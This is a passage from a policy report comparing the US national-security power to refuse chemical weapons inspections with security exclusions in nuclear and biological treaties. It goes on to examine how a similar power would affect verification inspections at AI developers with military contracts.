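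India objected to weighing equipment. Its officials sat on the Executive Council, where they had seen an agreement that let inspectors weigh boxes of munitions at an American site but not large containers of chemical agent. Smithson concedes that India might have learned of the American practice in some other way. Still, she can point to an agreement that Indian officials saw and an objection that matched it, which is more direct evidence than anyone has produced for Section 4.

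These governments limited what inspectors could do but did not turn them away. Russia was also more helpful than this episode suggests. Smithson reports that its officials helped inspectors repair equipment and volunteered extra documents to support Russia's declarations.

Other countries weakened inspections without an American example to follow. Germany, France and Japan pressed for a rule that would let host governments photocopy inspectors' notebooks, although the Secretariat's lawyers later advised that the treaty protected the notebooks. The members adopted the rule on 16 May 1997, a week before the Senate first passed the refusal power in Section 307, so it cannot have been a response to that power. By 1999 almost every country was asking for copies. Governments evidently had their own motives for restricting inspectors, and the United States mainly gave arguments and political cover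 to those that wanted to go further.

### The European protest of 1999

The largest protest by other members against American conduct was about the United States' delay in declaring its chemical industry, not about its power to refuse inspections. Inspectors could not make routine visits to American plants until the United States declared them, so European companies received a large share of the industry inspections while their American competitors received none. Smithson reports that Italy, China, France and Germany threatened in the Executive Council to stop inspections on their territory until the United States made its declaration. According to Tucker, the European states "finally rebelled" in 1999 and refused to accept any more inspections.

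The OPCW's budget put further pressure on countries that had not declared their industries. The 1999 budget provided for 88 inspections of plants with Schedule 2 chemicals but reserved 50 of them for countries that had missed a November 1998 cutoff. The Secretariat could not use those 50 anywhere else. By the end of August it had carried out 37 of the remaining 38, and no new declarations had arrived. These figures are from the December 1999 issue of the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, which opens with Tóth (1999), *Time to Wrap Up*.

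The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that the Director-General had expected only a "token rate" of industry inspections in the second half of 1999, when his staff could have handled two or three a week. To keep the inspectors busy, he arranged 18 additional visits to plants with Schedule 3 chemicals, in countries that had received few industry inspections. Some delegations expressed concern, but none opposed the plan outright. Industry inspections therefore continued in some countries, despite the European resistance that Tucker describes.

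The United States finally submitted its declaration the following spring. BIS's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000) announced the submission on 8 May and said the first inspections of American industry were expected within weeks. The protest may not have been decisive, since the Clinton administration had been preparing the necessary rules since 1999, but other governments had shown that they would resist when American conduct harmed them.

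Other countries made no comparable effort against Section 307. In 2004 Smithson found "remarkably little fuss" internationally about the measures that weakened inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. No member had formally objected even to the sample rule, which the United States had announced openly. OPCW officials worried about both measures, but they worked for the member states and were badly placed to lead a campaign against one of the most powerful.

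The responses probably differed because the missing declaration affected European companies every month, while the refusal power would not harm other countries until a President used it. The United States could also end the dispute over the declaration by submitting it, and some governments may have liked the idea of having a refusal power themselves.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

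As of late 2026, more than 29 years after the treaty took effect, no member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW and its members have only held practice ones. In October 1999 the Secretariat and the Brazilian government ran an exercise at a private industrial site that covered the whole process, from the request to the final report. Earlier exercises in Britain and the Netherlands had used military sites and simulated only part of the process.

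Members met in The Hague in February 2000 to discuss what they had learned. According to the Acronym Institute, they disagreed widely about the purpose of a challenge inspection and when a state should request one. Around that time, China, Russia, Iran and others were insisting that states consult each other before requesting an inspection. The treaty does not require this, but the argument makes a request politically harder, because a government that skipped consultation would have to defend that decision as well as its evidence.

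Governments have used the consultation procedure instead of requesting inspections. In October 2021, 45 members sent Russia formal questions under Article IX about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility and sent its own questions to several of the governments involved. No member then requested an inspection.

A government may also hesitate because its suspicion rests on secret intelligence. It does not have to hand over the intelligence, but inspectors have only a few days on site and need to know which building to examine. A precise request could alert the accused government to a spy or to the interception of its communications. Tucker offered this risk and the fear of retaliation as two possible explanations for American inaction over Iran. A country with many secret military sites has more to lose from an exchange of inspections than one with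 few.

Donald Mahley, a senior State Department official, gave a different explanation in 2008. According to the Arms Control Association, he said Washington was reluctant to request an inspection because it feared the political consequences if the inspection failed. This fear is reasonable, because a guilty government might have five days to move its weapons, and a team that then found nothing would appear to have cleared it. The accuser would lose credibility and find its next accusation harder to make.

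Tucker thought delay made this problem worse. The longer members left the procedure unused, the more dramatic the first request would seem and the more proof other governments would expect. No government has taken up his proposal to start with smaller questions, such as whether a state should have declared a particular plant. An inspection of that kind could be useful even if it found no proof of a secret arsenal.

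### Investigations in Syria and Ukraine

The most serious recent accusations have been about chemical attacks, and members have found ways to investigate them without challenge inspections. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The Executive Council decided that inspectors could visit any site that a member identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons program, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. This gave members much of what a challenge inspection offers, without the formal accusation or the twelve-hour deadline for a vote.

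From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission examined reports of further attacks in Syria. In 2018 the OPCW's members told its Secretariat to identify those responsible. The Syrian government refused to cooperate with the investigators, but they gathered enough evidence from other sources to blame the Syrian air force for several attacks. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member.

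Syria's case shows that a government can obstruct investigators without a law like Section 307, and that other members may punish that government. The case is an imperfect guide to how they would treat a refused challenge inspection, because they were also responding to chemical attacks and a false declaration. A powerful country that refused one visit to an aircraft plant could expect much milder treatment.

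Ukraine invited OPCW experts to visit in 2024 and 2025 and gave them samples from the front line. Laboratories found that the samples contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty forbids as a weapon of war. Ukraine controlled the places where the samples came from, so the experts did not need Russia's permission. The visits could establish that the gas was present, but not what a factory or laboratory inside Russia was making. To find that out, another member would still need a challenge inspection or Russia's consent.

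### A power without a test

Section 307 may have contributed a little to the lack of inspection requests. The Arms Control Association article treats the American exemptions as part of the reason, but they can hardly be the main explanation. Mahley blamed the political damage a failed inspection would cause. Many members had no such law and could have requested an inspection without being inconsistent, but none did.

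Both the American and Indian laws appear to allow the government to refuse some routine inspections, so these inspections offer a limited test of whether a government would use that power. By 2008 the OPCW had carried out about 3,000 inspections in 80 countries, and no public record shows either government refusing one under its law. Patel found no sign in public records that the OPCW was dissatisfied with India's cooperation. This suggests that neither country has needed the power for routine inspections, where inspectors visit declared sites and the hosts know what to expect. It is weak evidence of what a government would do if a rival demanded entry to a secret plant.

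Critics predicted that other countries would cite the American example to refuse inspections. This has not happened, but no government has faced a challenge inspection. If a government refused one now and cited Section 307, it would confirm the critics' fear that the law would provide an excuse, but it would not prove that the government would otherwise have let the inspectors in.

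## Security exclusions that treaty partners agreed to

An agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets the United States keep inspectors away from national security work without giving a reason. This gives the country about as much freedom as Section 307 gives a President, but the IAEA agreed to it. A treaty banning nuclear tests has a narrower exclusion that any member could use. Talks on biological weapons inspections failed in 2001, partly because the United States thought the inspections would expose its secrets.

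### The bargain behind the US Additional Protocol

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges most of its members to accept these checks, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear work. The treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such obligation. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would accept safeguards anyway, except where national security was directly at stake. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), this offer was critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. It assured them that American competitors would face the same costs and risks to trade secrets as their own nuclear industries.

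After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium near a building that inspectors regularly visited. IAEA members responded by negotiating a Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each country could add to its existing safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, a country declares much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

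About 60 countries took part in the talks, which began in 1996. Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation, described them in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium and Spain were the main opponents of strong inspections. They argued that the United States had little credibility in demanding rules that would not apply to it, that their companies would be at a disadvantage, and that their parliaments might not approve such an unequal agreement.

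They urged the United States to follow Johnson's precedent, which included a security exclusion. President Clinton then promised to accept every provision of the model except at locations and activities of direct national security significance. Wulf wrote that this "broke the logjam" and that without it there might have been no protocol.

The objectors therefore got the American commitment they had asked for, along with the exclusion. Wulf and the Bush administration were urging the Senate to approve the agreement, so they had a reason to stress its influence abroad. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, admitted to the committee that "one can never prove these things". But the administration also reported that the German and Japanese governments had used the American offer to persuade their own legislatures, which is more specific evidence that the offer mattered.

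The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, and it took effect on 6 January 2009.

### What Article 1(b) excludes

The US protocol contains the full model text and adds two security provisions. The main one, Article 1(b), requires the United States to apply the protocol except where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places and information connected with those activities (quoted in Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009, *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*).

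This test is stricter than Section 307's because the activity must have "direct" significance for national security, whereas Section 307 only requires that an inspection "may pose a threat". Brooks told the senators that Article 1(b) was not a "national inconvenience exemption". But the test is also looser, because the exclusion applies to any access to such an activity, even if the government has not found that a visit would do harm.

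The exclusion can apply at three points:

- The government can leave a site out of the list it declares to the IAEA.
- If the IAEA asks to visit an undeclared place, the government can refuse.
- If inspectors are already on a site, the government can forbid a particular method, such as taking environmental samples.

The United States planned to rely mainly on leaving sites off the list. It told the IAEA that it would declare only unclassified activities that inspectors could have enough access to check. The administration told the committee that declaring a site and then turning inspectors away would undermine its efforts to persuade other countries to accept inspections. Section 307, by contrast, applies only after someone asks to inspect a facility, when a refusal would be most conspicuous.

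Congress made part of the exclusion compulsory. The law that carries out the protocol (U.S. Code, 2006) bars the government from declaring, or opening to IAEA inspection, any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Uribe and colleagues report that the exclusion also protects contractors' own plants if they do defense work critical to American military superiority, and that the United States could in theory use it to block the protocol's inspections entirely.

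### Who decides, and when managed access is enough

The United States alone decides whether an activity qualifies for the exclusion. In practice, the department whose secrets are at stake makes the decision, so the Defense Department can protect a missile plant without the President personally deciding. Brooks testified that the country could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation" and that the IAEA had no right to challenge it. Mark Esper, then a Defense Department official, said the government could deny access "anytime, anyplace". The United States had used nearly the same words in the 1980s to demand inspections for chemical weapons.

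The United States also told the IAEA how it would interpret the provision. In April 2002 Ambassador Kenneth Brill wrote to the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, that his government would make "full and repeated use" of its security rights and did not have to justify doing so to anyone. The IAEA did not reply, but the United States had not asked it to. Committee staff later asked officials in Washington and Vienna about the letter and found no sign of a negative reaction. The IAEA's silence is weak evidence that it approved, but it had been told the US position seven years before the protocol took effect.

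Article 1(c), the second security provision, lets the United States use managed access instead of excluding a site. A separate arrangement with the IAEA lists possible measures, such as covering equipment, that closely resemble those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the convention requires a state to admit inspectors to a sensitive place through managed access, whereas the Additional Protocol lets the United States choose between managed access and no access.

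According to Brooks, the government would choose managed access only where it was confident of protecting its secrets. One suitable case would be a civilian nuclear project at a site that also does classified work. The model text requires a country that cannot give access to some locations to satisfy the IAEA by other means, but the State Department explained that invoking the exclusion removes this duty too.

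The Senate committee wanted more control over the exclusion than Congress has over Section 307. It recommended that the President notify Congress before adding a site to the declared list or removing one, and certify that each addition would not harm national security. These steps would let Congress see how the executive branch was using the exclusion, although the committee was more worried about the government opening too many sites than too few.

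### Why the exclusion did not defeat the inspections

In a country without nuclear weapons, the main purpose of the Additional Protocol is to find secret nuclear work. The United States is known to have nuclear weapons and not to declare all of its nuclear activities, so an excluded American warhead plant conceals no violation. The IAEA also has little reason to spend its limited budget looking for one. From 1993 until the committee reported in 2004, the IAEA inspected sites in the United States only at the US government's request, to monitor nuclear material that the military no longer needed.

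Chemical weapons are different because the convention bans them for every member. If the United States closes a building to chemical inspectors, nobody outside can tell whether it contains a legitimate secret or a forbidden weapon. An exclusion that barely affects the IAEA's work would therefore defeat the main purpose of a challenge inspection.

Wulf also considered whether other countries might copy the American exclusion, as critics had predicted of Section 307. He thought the risk was minor because no country without nuclear weapons had such a clause in its own protocol. He was more worried about how the United States used the provisions it shared with everyone else. He advised American officials to ask, before using one of those provisions, whether they would want Iran to have the same right. Section 307 does poorly on that test because Iran and the United States have identical obligations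 under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Despite the exclusion, the United States was the first nuclear-weapon state to host one of the protocol's new IAEA inspections, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website.

### Unequal treatment and the other four protocols

Some countries still object to the distinction between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, reported in October 2024 that some countries without nuclear weapons considered the older safeguards sufficient and the Additional Protocol an unnecessary burden. Egypt and some of its neighbors refused to accept more inspections until Israel joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or agreed to a regional ban on nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil had not begun to negotiate a protocol.

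These objections are more about the burden on countries without nuclear weapons than about the wording of Article 1(b). By then, 143 countries had Additional Protocols in force, so the American exclusion had evidently not prevented wide acceptance of the protocols.

The other nuclear-weapon states negotiated different limits. Britain and France have no national security exclusion, but their protocols cover only activities connected to countries without nuclear weapons. Both allow the new inspections in a limited form. Russia's protocol has an even broader exclusion than the American one, covering anything that would jeopardize its security or "national interest". This exclusion has little effect, because Russia does not let the IAEA inspect any site under its protocol. Neither does China. Both countries mainly provide information about nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that lack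 nuclear weapons.

A country can therefore claim a broad exclusion and still concede more than others do. The United States accepted the full model text, so it needed a way to exempt its military sites. Russia and China agreed to much less and had less to exclude.

A state can get special terms without being a recognized nuclear-weapon state. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also negotiated a reduced protocol. It requires India to report nuclear exports but does not let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Like the five recognized powers, India had no treaty obligation to accept full safeguards.

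### An exclusion limited by area

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and would let inspectors search for signs of a secret test. It opened for signature in September 1996 but is not in force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to *Frequently asked questions* from the CTBTO, the organization preparing to carry out the treaty.

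The treaty's Protocol, in the text published by the CTBTO (2022), lets any inspected country declare "restricted-access sites" within the inspection area. Each site may cover up to 4 square kilometres, and all of them together up to 50 square kilometres. Sites must be at least 20 metres apart, with clear boundaries that inspectors can reach. Restricted sites could cover at most 5% of an inspection area of the maximum size, 1,000 square kilometres, but a much larger share of a small one.

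Inspectors may still place equipment up to the boundary of a restricted site and look at all open ground inside. They must first try to do their work from outside. If they can credibly show that they need to enter, the country must admit some of them for specific tasks, though it can cover sensitive objects first. Whenever it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions by other means.

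The inspected country still has considerable control, because another paragraph gives it the right to make "the final decision regarding any access", taking its treaty obligations into account. A government could use this wording to argue that inspectors had not shown a real need to enter. It would be harder to use it to keep them all out once they had shown that need, because under the rule on entry some inspectors "shall be granted access".

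Limits on the size of restricted sites work for nuclear tests because an underground explosion can leave evidence well beyond a single building. Inspectors can listen for aftershocks and measure radioactivity from outside a restricted site. The same limits would work badly for chemical weapons, since 4 square kilometres could contain an entire factory and most of the evidence.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

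The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to create one. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text, and by July about fifty countries, nearly all the participants, accepted it as a basis for finishing the talks. The text included regular visits to declared facilities, with measures to protect secrets.

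On 25 July the United States rejected the text and refused to negotiate changes to it. Donald Mahley, the diplomat who later explained why Washington was reluctant to request a challenge inspection, gave the reasons in a speech reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). His main reason was that inspections would not catch cheats, because thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to the treaty and inspectors could visit only a few. He argued that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce reliable information.

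Mahley also thought that visits would endanger secrets. The United States had the largest declared biodefense program, so he believed it had the most to lose. In the biotechnology industry, a competitor could learn something valuable even from a plant's layout or total capacity. Companies would have to conceal so much that their precautions might look suspicious. A hostile country could also make false accusations that were expensive to disprove.

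The draft let countries leave some biodefense work out of their declarations, partly at American insistence. Mahley complained that these exclusions did not protect enough. He also complained that a cheating country could use them to hide "significant efforts" at facilities it did not have to declare. Critics at home had made much the same objection to Section 307. Mahley saw no solution, because declaring all biodefense work would expose too many legitimate secrets.

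He worried less about abuse of terms that the United States itself wanted. He acknowledged that some of the conditions it needed for Senate approval "would theoretically allow abuse", but said that his country did not use such provisions abusively and that observers would recognize abuse by anyone else. He did not identify the conditions in the speech. Defenders of Section 307 could make the same argument, but it requires other governments to trust American intentions while the United States remains suspicious of theirs.

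According to *A Turning Point to Nowhere* (Rissanen, 2001), Japan responded with disappointment and Canada with regret. The European Union did not accept that the costs outweighed the benefits, and Australia pointed out that the draft already contained measures to protect security and business secrets. Cuba accused the United States of holding the world hostage to its "hegemonic" interests. Three British academics, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), subtitled their paper *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

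The other governments could have adopted the protocol among themselves but decided not to. Diplomats told Rissanen that an agreement without the world's largest biotechnology industry would be meaningless, and that China and Russia would probably stay out if the United States did. The session ended on 18 August without even an agreed report.

American fears about secrets were only part of the cause. Mahley rejected the whole approach as ineffective, so a wider security exclusion would probably not have satisfied him. Australia also noted other serious disagreements in the talks, including over export controls.

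### How the cases compare with Section 307

| | Section 307 | US Additional Protocol | Test-ban treaty | Biological weapons draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed or unilateral? | Unilateral | Agreed with the IAEA | Agreed, but not in force | Never adopted |
| Who can use it? | The United States | The United States; Russia has a similar clause | Every member | Every member, if adopted |
| What does it cover? | Any facility where an inspection "may pose a threat" to national security | Activities of direct national security significance, and related places and information | Sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 in total | Some biodefense work, and secrets at visited sites |
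| Who decides? | The President | The US government, usually the department concerned | The inspected country, within the treaty's limits | No rule took effect |
| What replaces access? | Nothing required | Nothing required | A view from the boundary, other evidence, and limited entry if inspectors show a need | No rule took effect |

The Additional Protocol shows that other governments can accept an exclusion that a country applies by its own judgment and need not explain. They accepted it from the United States, which owed them no nuclear inspections, openly kept nuclear weapons, and offered access to its civilian industry in return. We can't tell from one agreement which of these reasons mattered most. None of them applies to Section 307, because the United States has promised chemical inspectors the same access as every other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention and may not keep chemical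 weapons.

The test-ban treaty is closer to the chemical weapons treaty, since it would bind all its members to the same ban. Its negotiators let every country protect some sites from inspectors, but they limited the size of those sites and required the country to help inspectors in other ways. Because the treaty is not in force, no government has tried to use these rules to restrict a real inspection.

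## What a similar power would cover at AI developers with defense work

Almost every leading American AI developer has worked for the US military since 2025, often supplying the same models it sells to the public. Inspectors would visit these companies under a treaty that limited the most powerful AI. If the United States claimed a power like the one in Section 307, a President could refuse inspections at far more sites than the few that hold military secrets.

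### Who does defense work

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers: Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). Kelly (2025), a vice president in Google's public-sector business, gave the same maximum for Google's contract.

The companies do more than sell software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. All four agreements let the department give the companies sensitive information, which could include test data for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. Google agreed to brief the department on how US adversaries use AI. An amendment to OpenAI's contract allows the company's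 engineers to work inside military commands. The government redacted its descriptions of some products it later added to the contracts.

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported. On 1 May the department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies for two levels of classified network. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, according to Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

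Anthropic was missing from the list because its talks with the department had collapsed. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September.

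The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one.

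Some developers also work with the military through weapons makers. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between OpenAI and Anduril, Microsoft and Palantir, and Meta and Lockheed Martin.

| Company | Publicly known defense work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 contract, classified networks, partnership with Anduril |
| Google | 2025 contract, classified networks |
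| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 2025 contract, classified networks |
| Anthropic | 2025 contract; the military was moving its classified work to other suppliers in September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Classified networks, partnership with Palantir |
| Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Classified networks |
| Nvidia, Reflection | Classified networks |
| Meta | Partnership with Lockheed Martin |

Chinese developers appear to have similar ties, but much of the public evidence comes from the US government. In January 2025 the Defense Department added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, which Tencent called a mistake. That June a senior State Department official said the developer DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence services. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so Beijing could describe almost any developer as relevant to its security.

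### What inspectors would need to see

Most proposals for an AI treaty depend on evidence about large-scale training, in which thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months to produce a model. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country has no undeclared computing, either at known data centers or at hidden ones.

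*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to start verification with little new technology. Each country lists its AI data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors visit, check that a random sample of the chips is present, and set up cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen.

Each data center also keeps a record of what its chips have done. Inspectors check parts of that record, for example by repeating a piece of the declared training in a data center that both sides trust. They then calculate whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden training run.

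A treaty might also require tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Inspectors would need to know that the tested model is the one the company uses. The surest evidence is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but anyone who copies the weights has the model.

| What inspectors check | What they learn | What defense work adds to its sensitivity |
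|---|---|---|
| Data centers and chip counts | How much computing the company has | Little, unless the site also runs classified work |
| Training records, code and data | What the company trained, and how | They may include military test data or methods |
| Model weights | Whether the company tested the right model | A rival could search a model the military uses for weaknesses |
| Test results | What the model can and cannot do | They may reveal how well it performs military tasks |
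| Records of use | Whether people use the model within the rules | Military users' questions could reveal plans and targets |

Chip counts would seldom reveal military secrets. Weights, code and training data are sensitive even at companies without defense contracts, because competitors would like to steal them. An AI treaty would therefore need to protect them strongly, and the same protection would cover many military secrets. Defense work matters most for test results and records of use, which may contain information the company would not otherwise have.

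### Applying Section 307 to an AI developer

Section 307's wording would let the President refuse an inspection of "any facility" if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security, so an AI developer would not need a defense contract to be covered. A President could decide that inspectors might help a rival copy an American model, and that losing the lead in AI would endanger the country. The War Department already called American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security" in its May announcement. A President who agrees could refuse almost any inspection of a leading developer.

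A defense contract would make it easier for the President to justify refusing an inspection. If the military uses a version of a commercial model, a foreign government that obtained the commercial weights could look for inputs that make both versions fail. The President could cite this as a specific military danger even at a site where nobody does classified work.

The word "facility" covers a data center or an office, but probably not a report that chips send automatically or an interview with an engineer in a neutral country. A government that wanted to refuse those would need broader wording or another law. The power also would not cover a commercial data center in Norway where an American company trained a model, because the Norwegian government would receive the inspectors.

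The dispute over Anthropic suggests that courts could disagree about what counts as a security threat. The appeals court's majority found it reasonable to worry that overly restricted models might shut down during military operations. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the department had kept pursuing work with a company it called a danger. Anthropic could bring these arguments to court because the designations cost it business, whereas a company that the President had spared an inspection would have little reason to sue.

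### A contract, a classified area, a facility or a company

A narrower law could limit the power to defense work. Its effect would depend heavily on what it protected, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a country has 20 large training sites. Eight of them belong to companies with defense contracts. Two of those eight host classified work, and five were used to train models that the companies supply to the military.

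| What the power protects | Sites it could close completely | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified areas | 0 (parts of 2 sites) | 0% |
| Work done under a defense contract | 0 (military data and versions of models) | 0% |
| Any site that trained a model supplied under a contract | 5 | 25% |
| Any facility that hosts classified work | 2 | 10% |
| Any site of a company with a defense contract | 8 | 40% |
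| Any facility the President chooses, as in Section 307 | 20 | 100% |

The effect of a contract rule could vary greatly with its wording. Inspectors could still examine the commercial model if the rule protected only the work done for the military, but a rule that protected everything that went into the product would also cover the site where the company originally trained that model.

These percentages count sites, but computing power matters more. If each of the contractors' eight sites had three times as many chips as each of the other twelve, a company rule would cover 67% of the chips rather than 40%, and a facility rule would cover 17% rather than 10%. In the United States, a company rule would probably cover an even larger share than in the example, because the companies with military agreements include most of the leading developers and the largest cloud providers.

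Cloud computing would extend the power's coverage further. A developer with no defense work may rent its chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which do have defense contracts. If the law protected every site of a company with such a contract, it would also keep inspectors away from the developer's training runs.

A company rule would also give firms and governments an easy way to avoid inspections. A government could qualify all 20 sites in the example by awarding every developer a small contract. Under a facility rule, it could do the same by installing one classified server at each site. A developer could also lose protection under a company rule for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Anthropic would have qualified as a contractor in July 2025, but its status would have been in doubt during the 2026 dispute, even though it might still have held sensitive information from its earlier work.

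Protecting only classified areas avoids most of these problems, provided the areas are small. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, with 2,000 of them in a closed hall. In a 30-day month, those 2,000 could supply 1.44 million chip-hours. If the treaty banned training runs of more than 20 million chip-hours, the hall would need almost 14 months to reach that limit. With 50,000 chips, it would need about 17 days. Inspectors could therefore tolerate a small closed hall if they could confirm how many chips were in it, but a large one could hide a violation.

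A facility rule could defeat the treaty even if it covered only two sites. A government that planned to cheat would do the forbidden training at one of them, so their size would matter more than their share of the total.

### How AI sites differ from chemical plants

Critics of the chemical weapons treaty expected it to affect thousands of American plants. Far fewer sites can train the most powerful AI models. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, but Scher and Thiergart expect only a small fraction to house AI chips. Refusing inspection at one AI site would therefore leave a larger share of sites uninspected than refusing it at one chemical plant.

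The difference could shrink if a treaty made it risky to cheat at large sites. Developers can divide a training run among several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might secretly combine sites with about 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might then have to watch many smaller data centers, some with military users.

Civilian and military work are also harder to separate in AI than in chemical manufacturing. A chemical plant usually makes a secret aircraft coating with different ingredients and equipment from its other products, so staff can cover that production line and open the rest to inspectors. An AI company can use the same chips for commercial and military models on the same day, and the models may share most of their weights.

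Physical measurements often would not show what a model is for. Help Net Security compares this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although both had the same first stage. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by their physical differences, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a translation program or a system for choosing targets.

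Software is also much easier to move than a production line. In the five days that chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait for access, a company could copy a model to another country and delete the original without any vehicle leaving the site. An AI treaty would need to require that computer records be preserved and network connections monitored as soon as someone requested an inspection.

The chips themselves are harder to hide. A company cannot move all the chips out of a large data center in five days without attracting attention, and records of the data center's electricity use exist outside the company. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could compare the number a country bought with the number they found.

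In one respect, an AI site may be safer to open to inspectors than a chemical plant. A trained chemist might remember a secret formula after a brief look, but nobody can memorize a large model. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Guards can stop an inspector from connecting a storage device to copy the weights, but they are less able to protect a clever training method, which an inspector could see in the code, remember and repeat.

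### Separate networks and checks from outside

The military's use of AI may also interfere less with inspections than one would expect from the contracts. The department sends its most sensitive questions to models on classified networks, which it keeps separate from the public internet. If a treaty covered only training, inspectors would rarely need to see those networks. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the military could run its own copy in a small, closed area.

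But the separation is incomplete. The contracts that The Intercept obtained provide for "iterative refinement" of the companies' leading models to address problems such as intelligence analysis. Military test data could therefore influence ordinary development and leave traces in the training records that inspectors want to see. Companies could reduce this risk by adapting models for the military at a separate site. Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military installations, which they think countries could arrange within one or two years.

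Some checks don't require anyone to enter the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests watching a data center's power use, heat and network traffic from outside, though it says these would probably give only "some clues" about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could identify forbidden training from power use alone if a government were trying to disguise it.

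They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Technicians could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions efficiently, but training a large model across many groups would take far too long. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any weights, code or data. They would still have to enter the building, but their visits would require much lighter safeguards than an inspection of the model.

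Visits could also be brief and narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest groups of chips and checking a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. For military sites, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices attached to the chips in a data center that has no outside connection. The only information to leave the building would be a short statement that the site had followed the rules, which other countries could verify.

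If such devices worked, a President would have much less reason to refuse access even to a classified data center. They are not ready yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress. Inspectors would also have to install the devices and check them for tampering, which they could not do if the government refused all entry.

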